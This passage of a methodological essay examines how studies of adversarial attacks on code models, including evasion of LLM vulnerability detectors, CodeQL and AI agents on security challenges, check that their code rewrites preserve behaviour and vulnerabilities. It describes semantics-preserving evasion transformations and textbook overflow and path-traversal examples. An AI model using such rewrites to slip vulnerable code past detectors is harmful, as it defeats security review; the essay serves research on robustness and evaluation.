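These figures come from different programs than the ones in the attack. AdvCodeGen attacks vulnerability detectors on functions from Devign and BigVul, another dataset of real C and C++ code, and neither dataset has unit tests. Jung and colleagues therefore measured validity on HumanEval-X, which contains programming exercises with tests in several languages. Of its 164 C++ exercises, they used the 160 that compiled and passed their tests before any rewriting. They then applied up to four rules in a row:

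| Rules applied | Compile | Pass the unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| 2 | 157 of 160 | 147 of 160 |
| 3 | 152 of 160 | 145 of 160 |
| 4 | 153 of 160 | 149 of 160 |

The compile rate of 97.19% is the average of the four rows. Jung and colleagues also describe the unit-test pass rate of 91.88% as an average, but it is the result for two rules alone, and the four rows average 93.9%. Since the attack can apply four rules, the last row is a better guide to its finished rewrites than an average that includes the perfect first row.

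On the functions that they actually attacked, Jung and colleagues checked only that the rewrite parsed. The validity rate there could be much lower, because some of the published rules work on typical exercises but fail on low-level C. One rule turns `if (C) A; else B;` into this:

```
switch (C) { case 1: A; break; default: B; }
```

This is correct for a comparison such as `x > 0`, because comparisons in C give either 0 or 1. But `if` treats any non-zero number as true. If `flags` is 4, the condition `flags & 4` equals 4, so the original runs `A` and the rewrite runs `B`. Programming exercises seldom test individual bits this way, but operating systems and emulators routinely do.

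Another rule adds an empty case to a `switch`. In the published example, `switch (x) { case 1: foo(); }` becomes `switch (x) { case 0:; case 1: foo(); }`. The new case has no `break`, so when `x` is 0, the program falls through and calls `foo`, which the original does not do.

A third rule can repair a vulnerability. It replaces `x + y > z` with a version that multiplies `x` and `z` by 2.0 and then by 0.5, which converts them to floating-point numbers. Suppose the program uses the comparison to reject data that is too long, and `x`, `y` and `z` are unsigned 32-bit integers. If `x` is 4,000,000,000 and `y` and `z` are both 1,000,000,000, the original sum wraps round to 705,032,704 and the program wrongly accepts the data. The floating-point sum doesn't wrap round, so the rewritten program rejects the data.

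The language model may avoid such mistakes, since it is also told to keep all unit tests passing. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that some rewrites did change behaviour, and their manual inspection found that renaming variables and changing types were among the causes. They suggest symbolic execution (analysing a program with unknowns in place of concrete inputs) or formal verification as remedies.

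*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* comes closer to testing the code under attack. Its tool, Strike, runs an automatic check on every finished rewrite, with a separate set of rules for each type of change. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* reports these results:

| Type of change | Passed | Failed | Could not be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
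| Renaming | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Inserting dead code | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Reordering statements | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Replacing control structures | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |

A pass means the rewrite followed the rules. The paper describes this as conservative evidence, not a proof. Reporting unverified cases separately helps because it shows the checker's limits. The unverified cases here are mostly changes to loops and branches, which also cause many of the subtle failures in C.

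The researchers also ran the rewrites of functions from Juliet, a suite of C test programs with known vulnerabilities. Between 98.39% and 98.78% behaved as before, depending on which model Strike was attacking. Vulnerable programs had to fail in the same way as before, and harmless ones had to finish normally with the same output.

But this result covers only about 88% of the eligible cases. The researchers excluded the rest because they could not match them to a source file, compile them, run them or get a consistent result. By this description, a rewrite that no longer compiled would have been excluded instead of counted as a failure. If every excluded case were a failure, the share that behaved as before would fall to between 86% and 87%. The true figure is probably higher, because some cases must have been excluded for other reasons.

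Better reporting would make these rates easier to compare. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* recommends that researchers measure how often transformed code compiles and publish their validators and reference implementations. Hort and colleagues would like a shared collection of transformations with proofs of correctness. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) claims only to preserve functionality "modulo ground-truth tests", and lists correct-by-construction transformations as future work. Until such a collection exists, anyone who reuses a transformation should check a random sample of its output on the new dataset and publish the number of errors as well as the verdict. If all 300 rewrites in a sample are correct, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%.

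## What does successful compilation show?

When Jung and colleagues applied two of their rules to each programming exercise, at least ten of the rewrites compiled but failed the unit tests. This is possible because a compiler checks whether the rewrite is a legal program but does not compare it with the original.

A successful compilation still rules out many mistakes. How many depends on the language and on how much of the build the researchers run.

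### From parsing to linking

Building a C program takes several steps. After preprocessing, the parser works out the structure of the text. The type checker then looks up each name and checks that operations suit their operands. Full compilation also turns each file into machine code, and the linker joins the files into one program. A validity check can stop after any of these steps, and each step catches mistakes that the previous ones miss:

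| Check | Invalid rewrite it catches | Invalid rewrite it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A loop conversion loses a closing brace | Two converted loops both declare `i` in the same scope |
| Type checking | Two converted loops both declare `i` in the same scope | A copied loop body repeats a label in inline assembly |
| Full compilation | A copied loop body repeats a label in inline assembly | A function has a new name, but another file calls it by the old one |
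| Linking | A function has a new name, but another file calls it by the old one | A global variable changes from `int` to `short` in one file only |

A tool that replaces a `do` loop with a copy of its body followed by a `while` loop can duplicate an assembly label. If the body contains `asm("retry: nop");`, the new program defines `retry` twice. The type checker accepts this because it treats the assembly code as a string, but the assembler, which runs later, reports an error.

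In the last row, one file might contain `int limit = 8;` and another `extern int limit;`, which declares a variable defined elsewhere. If a rewrite changes the type in the first file to `short`, the program still links, because the C linker matches names and ignores types. Code in the second file then reads four bytes from a two-byte variable.

Many attack tools stop at the first step, parsing, and use Tree-sitter, which, unlike a compiler's parser, produces a syntax tree even for broken code. It marks unexpected syntax with ERROR nodes and missing syntax with MISSING nodes. Jung and colleagues discard or regenerate any rewrite whose tree contains either.

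### Why duplicate declarations fail and captures compile

A compiler must find one declaration for each use of a name. If a scope contains two local variables called `i`, the program breaks a language rule and the compiler reports an error. After a name capture, every use still has exactly one declaration, so the rewritten program alone doesn't reveal that the captured use refers to the wrong one.

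Capture causes a compile error only if the types don't fit. Suppose a loop contains the line `total += x.n;`, where `x` is a struct (a group of named values) declared inside the loop. Renaming `total` to `x` gives `x += x.n;`, which doesn't compile because C doesn't allow adding a number to a struct. In the earlier summing loop, `x` is an integer, so the same renaming compiles.

Compiler warnings can help check a rewrite. The gcc option `-Wshadow` reports shadowing, although it is off by default. Ordinary code also triggers this warning, so researchers should look for warnings that the rewrite adds.

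Languages also differ in what they reject:

| Mistake in the rewrite | C | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses a variable that no longer exists | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Two local variables in one scope have the same name | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| A function can end without returning its value | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| It stores a fraction in an `int` variable | Accepts | Rejects | Does not arise |

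Two of Jung and colleagues' published examples can compile in C where Java would reject them. One changes `return x + y;` to `int tmp = x + y; return tmp;`. If `x` is 0.5 and `y` is 0.25, the original returns 0.75 but the rewrite returns 0, because C silently drops the fraction when it stores the sum in an `int`.

The other example removes a `goto` by changing `if(c) goto L1; ... L1: return x;` to `if(c) { return x; } ...`. Applied literally, the rule deletes the `return` that the function reaches when `c` is false. The C compiler accepts the result, and a caller that uses the missing value triggers undefined behaviour. The language model that applies the rules may avoid both mistakes, but successful compilation would not show that it had.

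A third rule changes `char x` to `int8_t x`. On an ordinary Linux PC, both types hold numbers from −128 to 127. On ARM Linux, `char` usually holds 0 to 255, so the rewrite would turn a value of 200 into −56. The rewritten code compiles on both machines, and even a test run on the PC would show no difference.

The check is weakest for Python. Python compiles a file before running it, but this step finds little beyond syntax errors because Python looks up most names only when it reaches them. Suppose someone renames `total` to `s` but misses the second use:

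```
def mean(xs):
    s = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

This compiles, and the error appears only when the program calls `mean`. If the file also has a global variable called `total`, the function raises no error and returns a wrong average. Beyond parsing, Python makes few checks at compile time, such as rejecting a function with two parameters of the same name (`def area(w, w)`), so a compile rate for Python is close to a parse rate. Separate tools such as pyflakes can find many undefined names without running the program.

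### Functions that never compiled

Because datasets such as Devign contain functions without their headers, the original often doesn't compile either:

```
int first(struct buf *b) {
    u8 n = b->data[0];
    return n;
}
```

In the original project, a header defines `u8` and lists the fields of `struct buf`. Without that header, gcc rejects the function and every rewrite of it, valid or not. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, cite types like `u8` as one reason standard compilation fails on such functions. They use three common workarounds, each of which biases the result differently.

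**Counting only new parse errors.** Tree-sitter can parse the function above without a definition of `u8`. It has trouble with some macros, however, so Sun and colleagues accept a rewrite if its tree has no more error nodes than the original's. This count is a rough measure. The documentation of Conjure, a tool for constraint problems that uses Tree-sitter, says that errors can be nested, so one mistake may produce several error nodes. *The Error Corpus*, a note on Tree-sitter's own tests, says only that the parser's recovery from errors should be "reasonable", and that changes to a language's grammar can alter the resulting tree. The same rewrite might therefore pass with one version of the grammar and fail with the next.

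The count can even favour a broken rewrite. This code uses a macro that expands to the header of a `for` loop:

```
FOREACH(p, items) {
    total += p->n;
}
```

Tree-sitter doesn't expand macros, so it will typically read `FOREACH(p, items)` as a function call and mark a missing semicolon after it. If a rewrite adds that semicolon, the number of errors falls from one to zero. But the semicolon is now the entire body of the loop, and the block below it runs once, after the loop has finished. Sun and colleagues' rule would accept this rewrite, and so would Jung and colleagues' stricter rule, which would also discard every correct rewrite that keeps the macro. Both rules work worst on code with many macros, where rewriting is also most likely to go wrong.

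Researchers can put standard headers such as `stdio.h` in front of each function before compiling it, to declare common types and library functions. This can make the check reject valid rewrites. Suppose a project doesn't include `stdlib.h`, and a rewrite renames one of its functions to `div`, declared as `static int div(int n)`. The new name is legal in the project, but the check rejects it because the added `stdlib.h` already declares another `div`. The check can also accept invalid rewrites. If the project's own header contains `#define size 64`, renaming a variable to `size` breaks the real program but passes the check, which doesn't include that header.

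**Keeping the functions that compile.** Rath and colleagues drop functions that Clang cannot parse into a valid tree, and Sun and colleagues use a set of functions that compile on their own. This makes a failure after the rewrite much more informative, because the original passed the same check. But the remaining functions use unusually few types or macros from their projects, so they lack many of the pitfalls of C code, and the validity rate will probably be higher than on the full dataset.

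Putting each rewrite back into its project and building the whole program is more reliable, because the build uses the right headers and runs the linker. This is a lot of work for a dataset that covers hundreds of projects, many in old versions, and each build still checks only one configuration.

### What Sun, Oprea and Wong found

Sun and colleagues tested five kinds of change to vulnerable C and C++ functions. They renamed an identifier or inserted a comment, an `#ifdef` block, an unused macro or a dead branch. They then checked the results in three ways:

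| Change | Followed the rules for that change | Added no parse errors | Still compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 100% | 98.0–98.6% | 1,303 of 1,434 (90.9%) |
| Comment | 99.0–99.5% | 100% | 1,434 of 1,434 |
| `#ifdef` block | 99.8–99.9% | 100% | 1,434 of 1,434 |
| Unused macro | 99.8–99.9% | 100% | 1,434 of 1,434 |
| Dead branch | 97.9–99.8% | 99.4–99.8% | 1,434 of 1,434 |

The ranges cover three detectors. For each detector, Sun and colleagues checked rewrites of the functions the detector had correctly flagged in their benchmark. The samples ranged from 1,121 to 3,454 functions.

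The compilation figures come from a different sample. Sun and colleagues took 2,000 vulnerable functions from the compilable part of PrimeVul, another dataset of C and C++ functions, and confirmed that all of them compiled once six standard headers were added. They then rewrote the 1,434 functions that one of the detectors, CodeAstra, had correctly flagged. Because the samples differ, the gap between 98% and 90.9% doesn't measure how many errors Tree-sitter misses.

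The results for dead branches suggest that the choice of sample can matter. A few dead branches added parse errors in the benchmark, but none failed to compile in the PrimeVul sample. Perhaps the benchmark contains macros that Tree-sitter cannot parse, which the self-contained PrimeVul functions lack.

Sun and colleagues attribute all 131 failed renamings to the header-name collisions. Every renaming in the benchmark had passed the first check, which requires that the new name not conflict with existing variables, but that check cannot detect header names when a function has been taken out of its file. Some of the 131 may be false alarms like `div`, since the original project might not include the same headers. A later version of the paper counts them as failed attacks.

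The check was also fairly lenient. Sun and colleagues ran `gcc -fsyntax-only`, which parses the code and checks its types but doesn't generate machine code or link anything. They also turned off warnings about implicit declarations, which are calls to functions the file never declares. Turning them off is reasonable for functions that call other parts of their project, but it can hide a renaming error.

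The paper's main text describes replacing a name within its scope, but the appendix gives the operation as `code.replace`, which in Python is plain text substitution. If the released tool works that way, renaming `len` to `size` would also turn a call to `strlen` into a call to `strsize`. No such function exists, but gcc would still compile the call, because another file could define the function. The error would appear only at linking, so the 1,303 successes could include programs that cannot be built.

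The perfect score for `#ifdef` blocks depends on the macro `DEBUG_MODE` being undefined. The inserted block contains a logging call, but the macro wasn't defined during the check, so the preprocessor removed the block before gcc could compile it. The template puts the block in front of the function, where C doesn't allow a standalone call, so a build that defines `DEBUG_MODE` would fail. Sun and colleagues verified that none of their 5,000 benchmark functions contains the macro, but a project can also define it in its build settings.

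The first version of the paper, from February 2026, describes the perfect scores as "compiler-verified proof" that the insertions preserve semantics, but a type check cannot prove that. The later version, retitled *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, limits its preservation claim to syntax and compilation. It explains that showing equivalence at runtime would require execution environments, which datasets of single functions don't provide.

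### Compilation as a goal in HogVul

The attack in *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines renaming with changes to loops and branches. The paper states that a rewrite must keep the program's functionality and remain compilable, but it describes no step that compiles the rewrites and reports no compile rate. The published algorithm finds the control structures in a function, chooses which to change and where, applies the transformation and returns the result.

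None of HogVul's five evaluation measures fills this gap. Four of them measure the attack's success, its efficiency, the model's loss of confidence and the variety of the rewrites. The fifth, CodeBLEU, scores how similar two pieces of code are in their text, syntax trees and data flow. A high score doesn't mean the new code compiles. The extra semicolon after `FOREACH`, for instance, would hardly change the text.

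The published results therefore don't show how many of HogVul's rewrites compile. Sun and colleagues' figure of 90.9% is not a valid substitute, because the two attacks choose new names differently and HogVul also changes control structures.

Compiling the rewrites wouldn't catch every fault in HogVul's rules. One rule turns a `switch` into a chain of `if` statements. The published example has no `break` between its cases, so the rewrite loses the fall-through, but both versions are legal C.

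The paper also shows why researchers should compile their examples in context. To compare HogVul with DIP, the dead-code attack from 2023, Yang and colleagues print DIP's rewrite of `seq_read_iter`, a function from the Linux kernel. The inserted line is:

```
string m_2 = "if (unlikely(err)) m->count = 0;";
```

In this example, DIP stores the copied statement as text, so the statement never runs. But the kernel is written in C, which has no built-in `string` type, so this line won't compile unless a header defines one. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe DIP's rewrites as compilable. Tree-sitter would accept the line, because `string` could be a type from a header, like `u8`. Compiling the function on its own wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because gcc would reject even the original for using kernel types such as `struct seq_file`. To find the mistake, someone would have to compile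 the rewrite with the kernel's headers.

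## What do tests, fuzzing and exploit replay show?

Many rewrites that change a program's behavior still compile. The direct way to find them is to run the original and rewritten programs on the same inputs and compare the results. This checks only the inputs tried, so its value depends on how many there are and where they come from.

### A test suite as a sample of inputs

Suppose a rewrite behaves differently from the original on a share p of the allowed inputs. If a researcher draws n inputs independently at random, the probability that at least one of them reveals the difference is

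1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Here p is the share of inputs on which a single rewrite goes wrong. The same formula described the audit by Hort and colleagues, but in that case p was the share of a transformation's rewrites that were wrong.

| Share of inputs that differ | 3 tests | 21 tests | 764 tests | 2,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3% | 19% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
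| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 53% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 7% | 18% |

MBPP typically has three tests per program, and APPS has 21. Even 2,000 random tests would have only about a one in two million chance of catching an error that affects a single value of a 32-bit integer.

Real tests are not random draws, and p depends on where the inputs come from. For example, the faulty subtraction in the sorting method gives a wrong answer for a quarter of all pairs of Java `int` values, but never for two single-digit numbers. If a tester uses only small numbers, p is 0, and more tests of that kind won't expose the fault.

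Programmers also choose inputs deliberately. Three tests, using an empty list, a negative number and the largest possible `int`, can find errors that thousands of random inputs would miss. But programmers also write similar tests, and ten that all sort a short list of positive numbers may show little more than one would.

### A renaming that passes on [1, 2, 3]

This Python function adds up a list:

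```
def add_up(a):
    total = 0
    for x in a:
        total += x
    return total
```

Now someone renames `total` to `x`:

```
def add_up(a):
    x = 0
    for x in a:
        x += x
    return x
```

A Python loop has no scope of its own, so the two variables become one. Each pass overwrites `x` with the next element and then doubles it. The function therefore returns twice the last element, or 0 if the list is empty:

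| Input | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3]` | 6 | 6 |
| `[]` | 0 | 0 |
| `[5]` | 5 | 10 |

The rewrite is correct whenever the last element equals the sum of the elements before it. This is true of only 45 of the 1,000 possible lists of three whole numbers from 1 to 10, so a random one has a 95.5% chance of exposing the error. But `[1, 2, 3]`, the first list many programmers would type, is one of the 45 and would miss it.

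Coverage, the usual measure of test thoroughness, doesn't reveal the problem. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of its possible jumps that they take. Together, `[1, 2, 3]` and `[]` reach 100% on both measures, because they run every line and both enter and skip the loop. Low coverage shows that the tests missed part of the program, but even full coverage doesn't show that the tested values were well chosen.

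Researchers should measure coverage on both the original and the rewrite, since a rewrite can add branches. Coverage can also reveal errors in inserted dead code. If a supposedly unreachable block runs during any test, its guard is faulty, even if the output stays the same.

A test can also miss a difference because it compares too little. Suppose the list contains three arrays from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, that hold 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Both versions of `add_up` return an array that holds 6, so a test that checks only the return value passes. But `x += x` in the rewritten version changes each array in place, so the caller's own arrays now hold 2, 4 and 6.

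### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on some runs of the same code and fails on others. Common causes are timing, random numbers, network access and state left by earlier tests. In Python, the order of a set of strings can change each time the program starts, so a test that expects a fixed order may fail on some runs.

Flaky tests make valid rewrites look invalid. If a suite has 50 tests and each fails by chance in 1% of runs, almost 40% of valid rewrites will fail at least one test. Running the original program several times before testing the rewrites shows which tests are flaky, and using a constant random seed repairs some of them.

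Researchers often drop unstable tests, but these tend to be the ones that involve several threads. Without them, researchers may not notice that a rewrite has deleted a lock. Repeating a failed test until it passes is worse, because a rewrite with a real timing error will eventually pass too.

### Weak tests in HumanEval

Weak tests have been a widespread problem in research on code generation. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) examined HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python exercises with an average of 9.6 tests each. Their tool, EvalPlus, uses ChatGPT to generate difficult inputs, then makes many variants of them, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It runs each function being tested and a reference solution on all the inputs and compares the outputs. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests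 per exercise.

The new tests exposed many wrong solutions. The usual score, pass@k, estimates the probability that at least one of k generated solutions passes every test. The largest drop in this score across 26 language models was 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the old tests outscored it on the new ones. Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of the reference solutions.

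One exercise is to return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's solution sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't keep the order. Python often lists a set of small numbers in ascending order anyway, so the function passed the original tests. HumanEval+ adds a case where both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, for which the standard Python interpreter lists the set as 8, 1, 6.

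The same method works for checking rewrites, with the original program in place of the reference solution. The original doesn't have to be correct, because a valid rewrite must reproduce its mistakes. HumanEval+ is still in use, for instance in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), so researchers who rewrite HumanEval functions have little reason to rely on the original tests. AdvCodeGen's unit-test pass rates on HumanEval-X may be too high because the tests can miss errors.

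The variety of tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues also produced a version with only 16.1 tests per exercise and report that it was almost as effective. They chose the tests by which branches each one covered and which wrong programs it exposed.

### Calibrating a suite with wrong rewrites

Some of those wrong programs came from mutation testing, in which a researcher plants a small error in a correct program, such as `<=` in place of `<`. The faulty version is called a mutant, and a test that fails on the mutant "kills" it. The share of mutants that a test suite kills is a more direct measure of its ability to find errors than coverage is.

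For checking rewrites, it makes sense to plant errors that transformations actually make, such as a captured name, a loop conversion that skips the update at `continue`, or a split condition that loses its `else` branch. The 23 transformations that Hort and colleagues rejected are another source of realistic mistakes. A researcher can apply them to the programs in the study, keep the results known to be wrong, and count how many the suite catches. For `add_up`, the suite with `[1, 2, 3]` and `[]` would miss the faulty renaming, but adding `[5]` would catch it.

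The share of wrong rewrites that a test suite catches affects how far a pass can be trusted. If 100 of 1,000 rewrites are wrong and the suite catches 80% of them, the other 20 pass along with the 900 valid ones, so about 2.2% of the accepted rewrites are invalid. If the suite catches only half of the wrong rewrites, about 5.3% of the accepted ones are invalid.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on which errors were planted. A suite that catches every skipped loop update may still miss integer overflows. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program. In `for (i = 0; i < n; i++)`, replacing `i < n` with `i != n` changes nothing if `n` is not negative and the body does not modify `i` or `n`. No test can detect such a mutant, so someone has to remove it from the count.

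### What fuzzing found that tests missed

In Dristi and Dwyer's differential-fuzzing study, 26% of the language models' refactorings changed what the programs did. The study also measures how much existing test suites miss. The models changed behaviour about equally often when asked to simplify code and when asked to speed it up. The rates varied far more between combinations of model, task and benchmark, from 8.5% when GPT-4o simplified HumanEval functions to 50.9% when Codestral optimised MBPP functions.

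A fuzzer needs a description of the inputs a program allows. Random bytes are useless for testing a function that takes two lists of equal length, for example. Dristi and Dwyer reused input descriptions from an earlier benchmark. GPT-4 had proposed the types and conditions in these descriptions, and people had checked them by hand. Atheris, a fuzzer for Python, then generated 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each complete program. Dristi and Dwyer classified a refactoring as non-equivalent if they found a single mismatch.

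They also ran the datasets' own tests on the refactorings that had failed:

| Dataset | Average tests per program | Non-equivalent refactorings | Of these, passed all existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 333 of 1,507 (22%) | 69 (21%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 194 of 766 (25%) | 42 (22%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 406 of 1,265 (32%) | 91 (22%) |

Existing tests passed 202 of the 933 non-equivalent refactorings. If all the refactorings that survived fuzzing also passed these tests, a researcher who relied on the tests alone would have accepted 2,807 refactorings, of which 7.2% were non-equivalent.

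APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, but its tests missed about the same share of errors. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of these tests follow similar paths through the program. The APPS programs are also more complex, which may make their errors harder to find.

The 2,605 refactorings without a mismatch may still contain errors. If the inputs were a random sample, 2,000 matching results would imply, with 95% confidence, that the original and refactored programs differ on at most about 0.15% of inputs. They could still differ at one special value, and only a proof can cover every input.

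The method can also flag harmless changes and miss real errors. It requires identical outputs, so a refactoring that adds floating-point numbers in a different order can fail because the last digit differs. Because timeouts were excluded, a loop conversion that runs forever after a `continue` would not have counted as an error.

### An early attack that ran its rewrites

Some early attack studies checked rewritten programs by running them. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), Quiring, Maier and Rieck attacked models that identify a program's author from its style. They used 1,632 C++ files from Google Code Jam, a programming contest, written by 204 participants who had all solved the same eight problems. They ran each rewritten program on the test input available for its problem, and the output was the same as before in every case.

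Quiring and colleagues tested the code they attacked, which is better evidence than a pass rate measured on other programs. They had also discarded broken solutions and expanded all macros beforehand, which avoids several failures specific to C and C++. But each problem had only one test file, and they acknowledge that matching outputs do not guarantee strict equivalence. Some of the library functions they exchange behave differently in rare cases, such as when memory runs out.

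One of their 36 transformations replaces a C++ `string` with the array `char s[1000]`, which they describe as "not strictly equivalent". A `string` grows to fit its contents, but the array has room for only 999 characters and an end marker. Before C++20, reading a longer word with `cin >> s` writes past the end of the array, and from C++20 on, it cuts the word off. Running the program on the contest input exposes this difference only if the input contains such a word.

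In older C++, this transformation can add a buffer overflow to a program that had none. That changes the correct answer for a vulnerability detector, but it hardly matters for identifying authors, since the program still has the same author.

### Why matching outputs can't show that a flaw survived

The opposite error, removing a vulnerability, is just as easy to miss. This C function copies a name into an array of eight characters:

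```
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[8];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello %s\n", buf);
}
```

Suppose a program stores a name in an 8-character array and prints a greeting. It works for names of up to seven letters, because the end marker takes one place. A longer name overflows the array, which an attacker may be able to exploit. If a rewrite enlarges the array to 64 characters, both versions print the same greeting for every short name. Tests that use only short names will therefore pass, even though names of 8 to 63 letters no longer overflow the array.

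Testing longer names doesn't reliably show whether a rewrite keeps the flaw either. Because the overflow is undefined behaviour, the original might crash on a name of 20 letters, or it might print the greeting normally if the extra characters land in unused memory. If it prints the greeting, the two outputs match even though the rewrite has removed the flaw for that name. A rewrite that keeps the flaw can also produce a different output, for instance if it reorders the local variables so that the overflow corrupts a different one.

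Ordinary equivalence doesn't cover such inputs, and fuzzers that filter their inputs never test them. EvalPlus discards inputs that violate a program's preconditions, because they can cause undefined behaviour and false alarms. That is sensible when judging whether a solution is correct, but a similar filter for `greet` would discard every name that triggers the overflow.

Many researchers rely on the design of their transformations to infer that the flaw survives. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) inserts unreachable blocks, comments, unused functions, spaces and line breaks, and reasons that since these edits preserve semantics, vulnerable functions stay vulnerable. This is probably right for such mild edits if the code that applies them has no bugs. The same inference is much less reliable for transformations that change types, conditions or array sizes.

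### Replaying a triggering input

A direct check is to run the transformed program on an input that triggers the flaw. A single run can confirm that the program contains the flaw, because one triggering input is enough. Testing can also refute equivalence between the original and transformed programs, but it can't confirm it, because equivalence is a claim about every input.

For `greet`, a researcher could first run the original with a 20-letter name to confirm that it overflows, then build the rewrite with the same compiler and options and run it with the same name. If the rewrite overflows at the corresponding statement, the flaw is still there. Strike's check on the Juliet programs similarly required vulnerable versions to fail in the same way as before.

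A failed replay is harder to interpret. If a rewrite enlarges the array from 8 to 32 characters, the 20-letter name no longer overflows it, but a 40-letter name does. The researcher should search for a new trigger, starting from the old one, before concluding that a rewrite has fixed the flaw. However, if the study requires exactly the same set of dangerous inputs, a rewrite that enlarges the array is invalid.

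A successful replay confirms one flaw on one path. The rewrite may still have broken the program's normal behaviour or added a second flaw, so the ordinary tests are still needed. Replay also can't validate rewrites of functions labelled as not vulnerable, because that label is correct only if no input triggers a flaw.

### Making overflows visible with sanitizers

Since an overflow may have no visible effect, replay needs a reliable way to detect it. Sanitizers are compiler options that add checks that run with the program. AddressSanitizer, which gcc and Clang both offer, places forbidden zones around arrays and other blocks of memory. If the program touches one, it stops and reports the kind of error and where it happened. For the 20-letter name, AddressSanitizer would report a stack buffer overflow during the `strcpy` call in `greet`. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects other errors, such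 as overflow in signed arithmetic.

A researcher can use the sanitizer's reports to compare the kind and location of the error, which are much more stable than the output after an overflow. The sanitizer makes reaching undefined behaviour an observable under the definition of a valid rewrite.

Sanitizers check only the inputs that the program receives, and they have gaps:

```
struct user {
    char name[8];
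    int admin;
};
```

Copying a ten-letter name into `name` also overwrites part of `admin`, which might give an ordinary user administrator rights. AddressSanitizer normally doesn't report this write because it stays inside the structure, so a clean report on the rewrite would not show that the flaw was gone.

Exploit replay also needs a program that builds and runs, which a dataset of isolated functions such as Devign doesn't provide. It needs an input that triggers the vulnerability, and that input may not be public.

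### Replay in security challenges

Replay is easier when the programs come with known attacks. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on security challenges in which the solver exploits a deliberate weakness to recover a secret text, the flag. They made 23 versions of each of 16 Python challenges by renaming identifiers, inserting code and comments, and applying an obfuscator. Their tool runs each challenge's reference solution on the rewritten versions to confirm that they are still solvable. They dropped challenges whose reference solution was faulty or was not a runnable program.

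Across 13 model configurations, agents solved the original challenges in 98.0% of attempts, but in only 28.4% after obfuscation alone. Without a working solution for the obfuscated versions, readers could suspect that the obfuscator had broken them.

Exploit replay is a weaker check when the solution doesn't use the rewritten code. In the challenge *Dynastic*, the solver receives an encryption program and a message encrypted with it. A reference solution that only decrypts the message would still find the flag if a rewrite had broken the program, but the agent would be studying code that no longer matches the message. For such challenges, researchers should also check that the rewritten program encrypts the flag to the same message.

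### How the CodeQL study checked that flaws survived

Validation without replay takes much more judgement. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) studied CodeQL, an analysis tool that traces untrusted data from a source, such as a web request, to a sink, such as a call that opens a file. They took 172 vulnerable data flows that CodeQL had reported in JavaScript packages and had a language model rewrite one function on each flow up to three times. After 70 of the 514 valid rewrites, CodeQL no longer reported the flow, although the researchers judged that the vulnerability remained. If a rewrite had fixed the vulnerability, CodeQL would have been right not to report it.

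The researchers first checked the syntax of every rewrite and let the model repair it up to twice. One of them then examined all 514 by hand. Where CodeQL still reported the flow, they took the report as evidence that the flaw remained. Where it did not, the auditor traced whether data from the original source could still reach the original sink without effective cleaning on the way. (Web-security researchers also call such cleaning code a "sanitizer", which has nothing to do with AddressSanitizer.)

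Some rewritten functions used a module that the file didn't import. The researchers added the missing import, ran CodeQL again, and kept the case only if the completed program was still vulnerable and CodeQL still missed the flow. This prevented them from counting a broken program as a failure of the analysis.

A second researcher rechecked all 70 confirmed cases and a random 10% of the others. For each confirmed case, the team restored one construct from the original while keeping the rest of the rewrite, and CodeQL reported the flow again. This is good evidence that changing that construct caused CodeQL to stop reporting the flow, but it doesn't show that an attack on the rewritten program would still work.

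Cao and colleagues built no exploits and say that their audit establishes only that the data still reaches the sink. However, data can reach the sink in a harmless form. In a path traversal attack, for example, a request for `/../../secret.txt` makes a server read a file outside its public folder. JavaScript's `URL` class resolves the `..` parts when it parses an address, so its `pathname` for this request is `/secret.txt`. The request still determines which file the server opens, but the path no longer leads out of the folder unless later code decodes it and exposes `..` parts that the parser did not recognise.

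Of the 70 confirmed rewrites, 43 use that class. Cao and colleagues judge that the vulnerability survives in all 43, which may be true where the program decodes the path later. If all 43 instead removed the vulnerability, 27 confirmed cases would remain among 471 valid rewrites, and the share that escaped CodeQL would fall from 13.6% to 5.7%.

They recommend that developers who see an alert disappear confirm the fix with an exploit test or by tracing the data by hand. An exploit test would also help here, and it would be simpler than one for a C overflow because path traversal involves no undefined behaviour. A researcher could place a file outside the public folder, send the same malicious request to both versions of the server, and see whether each returns the file. If only the original returns it, the researcher would try encoded forms of the path before counting the rewrite as a repair.

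## Can equivalence be proved?

Unlike tests and fuzzing, a proof of equivalence can cover every allowed input. No method can find a proof for every valid rewrite, but many of the rewrites researchers use have short proofs.

### Why no checker works for all programs

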